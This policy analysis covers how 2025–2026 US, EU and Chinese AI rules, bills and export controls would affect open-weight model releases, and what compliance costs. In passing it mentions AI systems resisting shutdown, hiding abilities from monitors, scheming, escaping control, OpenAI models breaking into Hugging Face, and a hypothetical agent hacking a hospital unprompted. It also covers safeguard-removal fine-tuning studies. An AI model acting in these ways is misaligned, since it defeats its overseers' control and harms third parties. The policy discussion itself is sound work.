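The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at the prevailing U.S. cloud price. That is about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices. The FLOP equivalent would rise as computation became cheaper, so, unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, the bill would not come to cover poorer developers.

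The duties would apply only to a company that also operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down. It would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to use these powers.

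The incidents that count are mostly cases in which the system acts against its operator's wishes. They include resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Deliberate use of a model to build a weapon would not clearly qualify. SB 1047 covered that kind of misuse, which is the main worry about published weights.

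A company that only uploads weights does not run a hosted service, so the bill would not apply to it. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu confirmed in a television interview in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. He called them "a difficult problem" because their developers cannot fix downloaded copies.

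The bill applies to whoever runs the system, even if another company trained it. Suppose a cloud company earned $600 million in a year by hosting an open-weight model that cost $150 million to train. The cloud company would have to be able to shut down the copies it hosts, which it could easily do. The developer that gave the model away would have no duties, and neither would a bank running the same model on its own computers for its own staff.

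A company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from hosting it would have to be able to "shut down such technology", but the bill does not make clear whether that includes copies that others have downloaded. Another provision refers to stopping a technology "of such covered entity", which suggests that the duty covers only the company's own service. SB 1047's final text settled this question with the words "controlled by a developer", which would also settle it here.

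The bill would also let the department change who has to comply, by requiring it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Among other factors, the department would have to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could treat publication as a reason to exclude a model, since nobody can recall published weights, or as a reason to include it.

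If the department included published models and required their developers to be able to shut down every copy, no developer that publishes weights could comply. The fine could reach $2 million a day (about $730 million a year), or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This would in effect ban open release for the models and companies covered, and the department could impose the ban without another vote in Congress.

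The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. If the department did extend the rule to published weights, this exemption would favour more restrictive licences, because a developer could use it with a research-only licence but not with one that allowed all uses, as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

Critics of the bill have mostly raised other objections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expected companies to do the minimum the rule required instead of competing on safety.

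Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted a kill-switch requirement, but that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain.

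### Showing that a model is safe without controlling it

Under a standard like SB 1047's, a developer that wants to publish a model's weights needs evidence that the model will be safe enough once the developer no longer controls the copies. People who download the model can remove its built-in safeguards, so the evidence has to cover what the model can do without them.

OpenAI looked for this kind of evidence in a worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b, its larger gpt-oss model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the researchers trained the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

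The researchers then compared the altered model with other models on tests of dangerous abilities. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched it without special training. OpenAI concluded that publication would add little to what people could already do.

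A similar study could have helped a developer show reasonable care under SB 1047, since the findings of such a study do not depend on the developer controlling the model after release. But OpenAI tested its own product and judged the results against its own risk levels, and a hostile government might get more out of the model than OpenAI's researchers did. The search tools and software that people connect to the model will also improve, so a finding from 2025 may understate what the same model can help someone do in 2030.

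The study also gives little evidence about models above the compute thresholds. By Heim and Koessler's conversion, the chip time that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b comes to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. A developer could run the same test on a larger model but might get a different result. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. By the reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, publishing an open model with the same abilities as ChatGPT agent would have been much harder to justify.

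As open models improve, developers can more easily argue that a new release adds almost no danger beyond what is already available. If reviewers were right that Kimi K3 comes close to the best public models of early 2026, the developer of a slightly weaker model could make this argument. SB 1047 would have accepted part of it, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, including from a smaller open model below the threshold. Each release that relies on the argument makes the next one easier to justify, but the first company to publish a model with a new dangerous ability could not use it.

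The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help with both medicine and weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out and some on unfiltered data, and compared them.

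The filtered models performed much worse on the filtered subjects and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose developers had added safeguards after the initial training.

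Filtering training data appeals to developers that publish weights because the safeguard is missing knowledge, which goes with every copy of the model, and the developer does not have to monitor anyone. The filtering has to be done before training starts, which is also when SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol. A company that has already trained its model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it to get the same benefit.

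Filtering alone would not prove that a model is safe. In the same study, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool might. A model that reasons well and can read the right documents may not need to have learned them in training. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because writing good software takes much of the same knowledge as finding flaws in it.

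The models in the study were also small, each trained on about half a trillion tokens with roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a few thousandths of the European threshold. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data. The study tested further training only up to 300 million tokens. For a model with 405 billion active parameters, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible after further training on up to about 12 trillion tokens, 40,000 times as many.

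A developer could use both methods, first filtering the data and then testing the worst case, including with search tools. This could give a court or regulator reasonable grounds to accept that a model was safe to publish, but it could not satisfy a rule that requires the developer to stop or repair every copy later.

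## Approval before release: licences, government reviews and export permits

A reporting threshold determines which developers must send documents to an authority. If the same threshold triggers an approval duty, the developer cannot release or export the model until an official agrees. In the European example above, a company with a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model sends the AI Office a report on risks and safeguards and can upload the weights the same day. Under an approval duty, it would send the same report but have to wait for approval before uploading the weights.

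A company can test a model or write a report itself, but it needs officials to approve a release. An approval duty is a de facto ban on open release if approval is impossible or too burdensome to get for everyone who publishes weights, which depends largely on how officials decide. If the law sets criteria that a model can meet even with its safeguards removed, approval only delays publication. If officials may refuse for any reason, or assume that the developer will keep control of the model, an open release may never get permission.

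A law can treat officials' silence as consent after a deadline, or it can forbid release until they say yes. Under the second kind of law, an understaffed office can block models without refusing any. Kumar and Manning's central forecast implies that 23 models will cross 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If an office could review one a month, 11 of them would still be waiting at the end of the year, and reviewing those would take another 11 months.

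### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, citing GPT-4 as an example. Companies would have needed programmes for managing risk and testing models before release.

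Howard's warning about safety guarantees fits proposals like these better than it fits any threshold now in force in the United States.

Some proposals targeted open release itself. A March 2024 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the US State Department, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Such a law would ban the open release of those models outright.

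None of these ideas became law. Romney followed his framework with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), but introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that started with testing and left licensing for later. It would require the Department of Energy to set up standardised tests, some classified, within 90 days. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would estimate how likely a model is to escape control, help a foreign adversary build a weapon or engage in "scheming behavior".

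Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The options include licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary by MIRI, an institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. The bill also mentions nationalisation as a way to manage superintelligence. Critics who see testing thresholds as a first step towards licensing can fairly cite this bill, although Congress would have to pass a separate law to introduce licensing.

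### Three American bills

CSIS describes a shift away from licensing after 2023, as the federal government came to oppose state regulation and lawmakers increasingly agreed that companies should have to publish safety frameworks. Licensing returned to Congress in late 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

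*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and whether a model needs approval before release.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release |
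|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Revised version of a July bill | Independent organisations | The government may block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

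The bills target the most advanced models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and allowed a new Under Secretary of Commerce to raise them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The June draft it grew from would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, a startup with less revenue could have published a model of any size without federal duties, but California requires the same startup to report incidents.

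Hashim and colleagues mention no separate treatment of open weights in any of the three bills. If there is none, publishers of open weights would face the same rules as companies with closed models, and the effect on them would depend on the standard officials applied.

**The MONITOR Act** comes closest to the licences that critics feared in 2023. If Nvidia used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that the bill covered and wanted to publish the weights, an independent organisation would test the model and the regulator would decide whether Nvidia could release it. If the model stayed harmless even after the testers removed its safeguards, the regulator would have no safety reason to refuse. If removing them made the model dangerous, the regulator would probably refuse, though it might approve a closed version.

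The EU's Code of Practice can lead to the same two results, but there the company makes the first judgement. A company that considers its model's risk acceptable can publish the model and defend the decision afterwards. Under the MONITOR Act it would have to persuade the regulator first. The regulator has reason to be cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it approved, while few people would notice a useful model that never came out. The bill would therefore ban open release for models that are dangerous without safeguards, and possibly in doubtful cases too. It would not meet the definition of a de facto ban for models that testers could show to be harmless, unless approval took too long.

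**The SAFE AI Act** would require models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This could help open developers, because evaluators with direct access could train a model further to see what an outsider might do with it. Whether an open developer could pass would depend on the standards, which nobody has written yet.

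The draft's liability rules might burden open developers more than its tests would. A developer would be liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a small business runs an agent on downloaded weights, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. If the original developer had to pay regardless of fault, it would face the extra burden on open developers that Bommasani and colleagues describe. This could persuade a company not to publish a model even after the government had cleared it. Limiting liability to copies that the developer operates would remove most of that burden.

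The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the "inputs" used to develop them. The most obvious input is computation, and a limit on it would restrict training whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect only 18 months after enactment, but the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost at once. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), officials would use it when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". Nobody can recall published weights, so this power matters to open developers mainly in the days before they upload them, and officials who know this may act early.

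**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that disobeyed. Very few releases would pose such a risk, so developers could normally publish without asking, and the power would not be a de facto ban. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the revised version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

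None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, but Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company with a closed model can withdraw its service from a state with strict rules and keep operating elsewhere, but a developer that publishes weights cannot keep copies out of one state. A single state could therefore decide in practice whether an open model is released anywhere in the country.

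### Proposals that reach further

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to get permission to operate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval.

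Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company" and sets no minimum size, so a twelve-person laboratory that published a small open model could need a charter unless Congress excluded it. Under the threshold rules, that laboratory would probably have no duties. Supporters of thresholds can cite the charter requirement as an example of what they want to avoid. For small commercial publishers, the charter could amount to a ban in practice, depending on its price and conditions. Jayapal has published the framework but has not introduced a bill.

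On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his own outline of legislation, which included independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This wait would apply to the company's own use of the model, so it would delay an open release only if lawmakers also counted publication as a use, on the grounds that outsiders could start building on the weights the day they came out.

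Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which they define as a model that could match or exceed human cognitive performance. Developers would have to stop at that level whether or not they published their models' weights.

AP reported in December that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, so any of these proposals would be hard to enact even under a Democratic Congress. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined Trahan's revision.

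### The June 2026 order and the restrictions on Anthropic

Trump's administration began reviewing models before release. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before they gave access to "trusted partners". According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests to identify which models the review should cover.

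The order replaced a compute threshold with a capability test. It can therefore cover a strong model trained with little compute, but because the test is secret, nobody can know a model's score until the government runs it. The government also has no simple way to tell which companies should submit models, so it depends on them to come forward. Using a compute threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would solve that problem.

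Within weeks, the administration also used compulsion. It imposed export controls, which did not involve a compute threshold, by telling Anthropic in a Commerce Department letter that it needed a licence. This forced the company to remove public access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One of the legal grounds was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That section concerns emerging technologies and allows the department to impose interim controls by informing a company directly.

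The government then approved the release of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It also asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied, calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Lau and colleagues. The department had in effect required permission for two closed models, and their users lost access, whereas a firm running a downloaded model would have kept its access.

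The administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for reviews in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. June's events support this view, because a company that skips a voluntary review has to consider that the government may send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

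The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. If so, the strongest review now operating in the United States applies only to closed models, the reverse of what critics of regulation predicted in 2023. The exemption also makes little sense as a safety measure, because a company cannot undo an open release.

The exemption followed a dispute about open models. In July the administration considered limits on open weights, according to Masnick (2026), and most of the AI industry objected in the open letter that Nvidia organised. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later. The government could change its position again, and developers have no published text to rely on because the framework is secret.

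It is unclear whether the government could stop an open release the way it stopped Anthropic. American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has made available to everyone, so after publication there would be nothing left to license. The government might forbid the upload by letter beforehand, but a company could argue that the rules allow publishing. No court has decided the question for a powerful model's weights.

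If the reported exemption holds, the order and its framework are not a de facto ban on open release. Even without the exemption, a 30-day review would only delay publication. A developer could submit the weights, let trusted partners try them and then publish. Unlike OpenAI, it could not widen access in stages afterwards, because uploading the weights gives them to everyone at once. But if reviewers found a danger that only monitoring could control, the developer would have to keep the model closed.

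The White House has since set deadlines for the companies that signed its AI accord in September, which include Meta and Nvidia. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee is to aim to review compliance. The accord is voluntary, and the auditors are to check on the companies rather than approve each model, so Meta or Nvidia could meet the deadlines and still publish weights.

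### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which limited sales of advanced chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The requirements were looser for companies based in the United States and allied countries.

The rule exempted open-weight models. An American company with a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might have needed a licence to move the weights to a foreign data centre, but could have published the same weights without one. The exemption reflects the logic of export control, which is meant to keep a technology from particular people and has little purpose once everyone has it.

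Open models would also have loosened the controls on closed ones, because the rule did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. For example, if someone had released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, companies could have freely exported weaker closed models, even those above the original threshold.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies would have had to comply, so no company had to apply for a licence under it. The rule was not a de facto ban on open release, and it would have given companies a small incentive to publish their weights. It also shows that lawmakers can exempt open weights from an approval requirement based on a compute threshold in a few words.

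### China's Announcement 48

China has proposed an export permit that does cover open weights. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce released Announcement 48, a draft prepared with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk reports that the licences would cover the weights of the most advanced models and the private technology behind them, such as source code, key checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training) and more efficient training methods.

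A model would come under the rule if it met any of these tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- capability at a "global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Press accounts differ on whether a model has to meet all of the tests or only one. ChinaTalk reads the draft as requiring only one, and compute estimates support that reading. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP, so if a model had to meet every test, the rule would currently cover nothing and the ministry would have had little reason to introduce registration immediately.

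The size test is the only one that covers open models like Kimi K3 without a dispute over rankings. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, as do ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The rule counts total parameters, so a mixture-of-experts design does not keep a model under the threshold. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have not yet passed two trillion but have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to cross the threshold. A laboratory could stay below it with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, but that model might still qualify by rank.

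The ranking test is much vaguer. The top ten can refer to overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests users send worldwide. The draft doesn't specify a ranking body, and rankings often differ. A cheap and popular model could need a licence because many people use it, even if dozens of models were more capable.

The test is also hard to apply to an open release, because the developer needs a licence before exporting the weights, but most public rankings appear only after a model comes out. If the developer uploads the weights immediately, the model is already public before anyone has ranked it. If the developer first offers the model through its own service, testers have time to rank it, and a high place could then require a licence to publish the weights. The test would therefore discourage developers from releasing models cautiously,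 in stages.

### How a Chinese laboratory would get permission

China's existing regulations give the Ministry of Commerce 30 working days to examine an application to export a restricted technology. If it agrees, the exporter signs a contract with the foreign buyer and submits it, and the ministry has another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The two reviews can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks. That delay would hurt a laboratory in a competitive market, but it would not be a ban.

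Publishing weights does not fit this procedure well because there is no buyer or contract, and the laboratory cannot list the recipients when anyone can download the files. The ministry seems aware of this, since it asks exporters on its registration form to describe exports not made under a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

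The registration system took effect on 16 October, before the ministry had received any comments on the draft, and will last until the revised list takes effect. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that introduced registration alongside a draft. Companies have to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it to someone abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. Publishing model weights under an open licence arguably counts as licensing, because it lets anyone abroad use them, but under the announcement exporters have to judge this for themselves.

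Registration is a reporting duty, which ChinaTalk interprets as a way for Beijing to collect information before it decides what to license. The interim system is not a de facto ban on open release, because a laboratory that plans to publish weights can meet the requirement by filling in a form.

The draft may even have encouraged open releases for a time. The ministry has clarified that the restriction does not cover technology already public through open weights or published papers, so a laboratory with a model above two trillion parameters has a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final. Kimi K3 is already public, so the rule would not affect its users, but Moonshot would probably need a licence to publish new weights of a similar size.

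### Whether the Chinese licence would be a ban

The reason for a licence affects who can get one. An American or European reviewer concerned about weapons might approve an open model after tests showed that it was harmless. ChinaTalk classes the Chinese controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, although Xi Jinping has linked that goal to national security. Safety tests would not satisfy a reviewer who wants to keep the technology from foreigners, and that reviewer would have more reason to refuse a better model.

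The rule would also favour closed models more directly than any Western threshold does. A Chinese company can offer a closed model to foreign customers online while keeping the weights in China, so it gives away much less of its technology. A company that publishes weights exports them, and it cannot avoid the rule by publishing only for Chinese users, because someone could copy the files abroad within minutes.

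Another proposal would grant licences for open-source exports automatically. If officials had to approve every such application, the licence would work like the current registration, and developers could keep publishing. A licence that officials had to grant within a few days would add little burden to a release, but if they could suspend it for sensitive models, the strongest releases would still be at their discretion. The rule would also have to define "open source", and a strict definition, such as one that required training code, would exclude most Chinese models.

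Without automatic approval, the draft would require approval for the strongest open models and set few limits on the reasons for refusing it. This would not meet the definition of a de facto ban if the ministries usually approved releases. They may have a reason to do so, since ChinaTalk notes that open release has helped Chinese companies win trust and users abroad. If they usually refused, the draft would ban publishing the largest Chinese models, because publishing weights worldwide also exports them.

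The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. No final version was known by early December, so Chinese developers still had to register their exports but did not yet need a licence under the new list to publish weights.

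## What compliance costs, and which firms want the rules

The critics' third premise is that compliance costs fall hardest on smaller developers. This is true of costs that don't depend on company size, such as writing a safety report, which takes about as much work for a startup's model as for Google's. How much this harms competition depends on how the cost of compliance compares with the cost of training, and on whether small developers have to comply at all.

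### The price of a run at each threshold

Heim and Koessler's estimates, $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, use a chip price that they call optimistic. They also assume fast chips. At $1.80 an hour, $70 million rents about 39 million hours on Nvidia H100s, so each chip would have to perform about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 70% of its top speed. Meta managed about half that in practice. It reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, and an hour has 3,600 seconds:

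3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second

At 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second and $2 an hour, a run at the American threshold costs more than twice Heim and Koessler's figure:

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million chip-hours ≈ $160 million

A run at the European threshold takes a tenth of that, or about $16 million.

Two outside figures suggest that this estimate is about right or a little low. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4's training run, citing Epoch's database. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $33 million by the method above.

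The estimate depends on the rental price. At $1.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $120 million, and at $3 it would cost $240 million. The H100 is an old chip by late 2026. If the cost of computation has kept halving every two years, a company renting newer chips might pay about $80 million.

Developers also spend a lot on staff. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up the hardware, energy and staff costs of the largest models. For GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2–6% of the total. They found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At $160 million for 10^26 FLOP, a $1 billion run would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly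 more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

Most official estimates of compliance costs are for AI products other than general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated the cost of the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a system worth €170,000, the Commission expected €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the assessment has no figure for them.

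In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office made a much higher estimate of roughly $600,000 to bring one high-risk system into compliance and another $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The two estimates for the same class of product differ by a factor of about 40, so the result depends heavily on which costs an estimator counts as new.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared compliance costs for several general-purpose models with the total investment in them, and concluded that the burden was modest even under the most heavy-handed requirements. The estimate was based on an article in the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the final Act. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had argued for binding rules on such models. The Code of Practice gives no cost figure and states only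 that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

Reporting alone costs little. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under Executive Order 14110, it estimated that they would take about 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies covered. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million.

The table below compares three possible compliance costs with three sizes of training run. The lowest is the German figure with three years of annual costs. The other two illustrate what a company might spend on outside testers or a permanent safety team.

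| Compliance cost over three years | $16 million run (10^25 FLOP) | $160 million run (10^26 FLOP) | $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 31% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 125% | 12.5% | 2% |

The bottom row is plausible for a company that follows the whole safety chapter of the EU's Code. Ten safety specialists who cost $500,000 a year each come to $15 million over three years, before any outside evaluators. That is about as much as the computation for a $16 million run, but only 1.5% of the computation for a $1 billion run. These shares are somewhat too high because they leave out what the company spends on staff and experiments. A developer with a $16 million model can also try to persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, which would spare it most of this work.

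Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, saw the same difference in the Code's second draft. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged the most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies", but added that this did not mean all was well.

The third premise is therefore true at the European threshold and weak at the American one. A developer that can pay $160 million for a training run can afford any of the compliance costs in the table, though the largest would be a strain.

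### Delay and fines

Waiting for approval can cost a small laboratory more than paperwork does. A laboratory that spends $50 million a year on staff and depends on a single model would spend $12.5 million on staff during a three-month wait, more than three-quarters of the price of a $16 million training run. A company with older models on sale would keep earning meanwhile. No threshold rule in force makes a developer wait for approval, so this cost would arise only under proposals such as the MONITOR Act. The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a wait, since a signatory must finish its safety framework two weeks before release, but it can write the framework while the model is still training.

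Fines also weigh more on small companies. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a startup with €30 million in sales, that is half a year's sales. For a company with €100 billion, the 3% maximum is about 11 days of sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the startup would probably pay far less, but its investors and lawyers still have to consider the worst case.

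Under the July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, however small its revenue, could owe up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting rules. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a startup that reported an incident a month late could face a penalty of up to $30 million, nearly a fifth of what its training run cost. The bill gives the startup some protection, because the 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California's SB 53 does not fine developers with so little revenue.

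The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate than a fine. A company may pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty cautiously, or drop a release that the regulator would have accepted. Large companies face the same uncertainty, but they can spread the cost of one legal opinion over many models.

### Licensed verifiers and the shortage of auditors

Amuse on X compared the FRONTIER Act to a city with three licensed bridge inspectors and a nine-month queue. The bill's duties would apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, and two further tiers depend on money.

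| Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Added duties in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay fees |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months |

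The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the bill, explains how the two kinds of outside examiner differ. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and the verifier judges whether following it would reduce catastrophic risk enough.

A company in the middle tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI, so an auditor charging $2 million a year would add at most 0.6% to its spending over three years. Open release would add a little more work. The bill lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, so a company that first offers a model as a service and later publishes the weights might have to write a second report.

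Developers may find it harder to find a verifier than to pay one. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. To make the work more attractive, the bill lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists and protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model of oversight, expects a competitive market of verifiers to develop.

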